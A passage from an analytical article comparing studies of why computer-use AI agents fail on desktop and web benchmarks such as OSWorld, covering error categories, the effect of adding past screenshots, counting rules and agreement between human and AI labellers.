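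The WebForge figure needs caution because the agent completed only one of the 50 tasks. Almost every run was therefore a failure that could be labelled, and a fault in converting coordinates would also produce missed clicks in most tasks. The OSWorld result of 18.3 percent is surprisingly low too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* gives 72.1 percent for the same model on OSWorld-Verified at its highest reasoning setting. The two tests differ somewhat, but a gap of 54 points suggests that the harness or settings lowered the model's score. The failure rates therefore describe one set-up and may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in a better one.

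Choi and colleagues found that cognitive failure affected 82.6 percent of the OSWorld tasks and visual state misunderstanding 73.1 percent. Both were more common than hidden operation blindness, which they call the dominant mode. Hidden operations are what most clearly distinguishes OSWorld from the other two tests, and that claim is better supported than the claim of dominance.

The cognitive failure label doesn't help anyone decide what to fix, because it applies to practically every failed run. The judge's instructions call for percentages of all tasks, and the agent failed 81.7 percent of them. The figure for cognitive failure is slightly higher, which may be because the judge also labelled tasks with partial credit.

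### What past screenshots changed

Some agents look up recordings of similar tasks before they act. Choi and colleagues added full screenshots from such recordings to the model's input. They then tried a more selective version, which stored only the part of the screen that an action had changed, searched fewer recordings, and kept separate examples of recovering from mistakes. These are the results on OSWorld:

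| | No past screenshots | Full past screenshots | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | 67.1% |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1% | 69.6% | 32.3% |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1% | 78.8% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% | 22.5% |
| Tasks completed | 18.3% | 20.4% | 27.2% |

Full screenshots reduced mistakes about the task and the state of the screen but increased hidden operation blindness and grounding errors. According to the researchers, a full screenshot shows the model what a similar situation looked like but also fills its input with irrelevant buttons and windows. In the Impress task, the model with full screenshots correctly tried to click the sidebar icon but missed it, while the model with a cropped image of the sidebar clicked it successfully.

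The Impress example suggests another possible reason for the increase. A model that looks in the wrong menu doesn't reach the point where it could misclick the right icon. If past screenshots help it get further, it will encounter new difficulties, and its rate of grounding errors can rise even if it clicks as accurately as before.

Full screenshots raised the success rate by about two percentage points, or seven tasks, which could easily be chance. The selective version completed about 28 more tasks than the agent without past screenshots, which is stronger evidence of a benefit. But that version changed several things at once, and cropping alone raised success to 25.8 percent. Recordings of similar tasks are a form of demonstration, so only the runs without them are zero-shot.

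### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect the answer:

| | OSWorld-Pro | Dong and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | Every step | Each failed run, once | Each failed task or action, several times if needed |
| Rule | Did the step advance a subgoal? | Earliest decisive failure | Every failure visible in the recording |
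| Agents | 14 models, including leading ones | Mostly models from 2024 and early 2025 | GPT-5.4-mini |
| Tasks | Desktop | Mostly web | Desktop, web and single actions |
| Who labelled | GPT-5.6 Sol, tested against people | Two AI models and two groups of people | One AI judge |

Suppose an agent aims for a Save button, clicks just beside it 20 times and gives up. OSWorld-Pro would record 20 clicks without progress. Dong and colleagues would probably record a single checking failure, because one missed click is easy to correct and the run failed only when the agent didn't notice. Choi and colleagues' instructions for their judge list this behaviour (repeated clicks on the right target with no change on the screen) as a grounding error. The same behaviour could therefore fall into the largest category in one study and count as a grounding error in another.

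Counting by task also makes rare errors look common. If a run lasts 50 steps and errors are independent, a grounding error in just 0.64 percent of steps would affect about 27.5 percent of runs, since $1 - 0.9936^{50} \approx 0.275$. An error in 2.4 percent of steps would affect about 70 percent of runs, so a model that hits its target on nearly all clicks can still miss at least once in most tasks.

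Most wasted steps don't ruin a task. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 67 steps per task on OSWorld-Pro, and roughly seven made no progress, yet it completed 78 percent of the tasks. This supports looking for the error that decided the outcome instead of counting every error. But picking out that error means judging which errors the agent could have recovered from, which is partly a matter of opinion.

The results also depend on which error categories a study uses. Dong and colleagues have no category for misreading the screen, so such errors have to be counted under another one. Choi and colleagues found misreading in 73.1 percent of the OSWorld tasks. Misread values were also a major source of lost points in the office test by Artificial Analysis, where the best agents clicked almost perfectly. Neither Dong's nor Choi's study counts clicks on distractors separately, although they were the most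 common kind of miss in single-click tests of small models.

A fourth study helps to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the agents. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people find the earliest cause of failure in each of 204 failed OSWorld runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5. They attributed 110 failures to reasoning and control, 36 to perception, 25 to grounding and interaction, 13 to outside causes and 20 to none of these. Reasoning and control includes misjudging progress and failing to correct mistakes, so it covers most of what Dong and colleagues divide between planning and checking.

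Grounding and interaction made up 12.3 percent of these failures, close to the 13.9 percent that Dong and colleagues found for execution. This study used newer agents and only desktop tasks, but its rule was almost the same. The two categories don't match exactly, so the closeness is partly luck. Still, it suggests that the choice of rule explains much of why Choi and colleagues found higher rates of grounding failures.

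Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a failed run would succeed if its first cause of failure were fixed. They restarted 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet just before the mistake. Without a diagnosis, the agent completed 20 of them. With a person's diagnosis and suggested correction, it avoided the original mistake in 75 runs but completed only 46, so in at least 29 runs it avoided that mistake and still failed. The labelled cause was often a real obstacle but not the only one, which supports recording several failures per run.

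*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) labels a mistake separately from the failure to notice it, so annotators don't have to choose between them. They marked the step $t_r$ where the root cause occurred and the step $t_e$ where the agent first recognised that something had gone wrong. The delay is $t_e - t_r$, which is undefined if the agent never notices. For the agent stuck beside the Save button, these labels would record both the first missed click and the 19 repetitions.

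### How well labellers agree

Labellers agree fairly well about whether a run succeeded and less well about why it failed. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two labellers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two AI judges used by Dong and colleagues gave the same verdict on 92.7 percent of the runs, but kappa was only 0.71. Most of the runs were genuine failures, so two judges who labelled at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 75 percent of the time.

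The same two AI judges agreed only modestly on the causes of failure, with a kappa of 0.41. Two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs. Agreement between the groups was 0.59, apparently on the verdicts, and agreement across both groups and both AI judges was 0.36. The 104 runs included every run on which the AI judges had disagreed, so agreement on an ordinary sample would probably be higher.

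The evidence labellers see also affects their verdicts. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the recordings, the two AI judges changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts. One found eight wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found six instead of 10. A text log records the agent's actions and conclusions, but often not what was on the screen.

People can agree more often when the definitions are clearer and the annotators are trained. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, kappa between people was 0.77 to 0.88 on whether a run had succeeded. The OSWorld-Pro annotators reached 0.87 on whether a step made progress. Before discussing the runs, two people in the CUADebug study chose the same broad cause for 94.6 percent of them and the same step for 85.8 percent. But they were checking diagnoses that an AI had proposed, which may have steered them towards the same answer.

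AI judges did much worse at the same job. They matched the people's broad category in 43 to 61 percent of the runs and the exact step in 17 to 47 percent, depending on the judge and the agent. Zhang and colleagues also had an AI invent its own categories from the failed runs, working through them in four different orders. No two of the resulting lists shared a category name, although some of the ideas overlapped.

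This is a particular concern for the study by Choi and colleagues, where a single AI judge assigned every label. That study used a different judge and different categories, so these error rates don't apply to it directly. Still, inconsistent labelling could easily account for the 3.5-point fall in visual state misunderstanding with full past screenshots. The 41-point fall with the selective version is much harder to explain that way. The labels in the study by Dong and colleagues are good enough to show that planning and checking together caused far more failures than execution (91 against 17), but not that checking caused more than planning (48 against 43).
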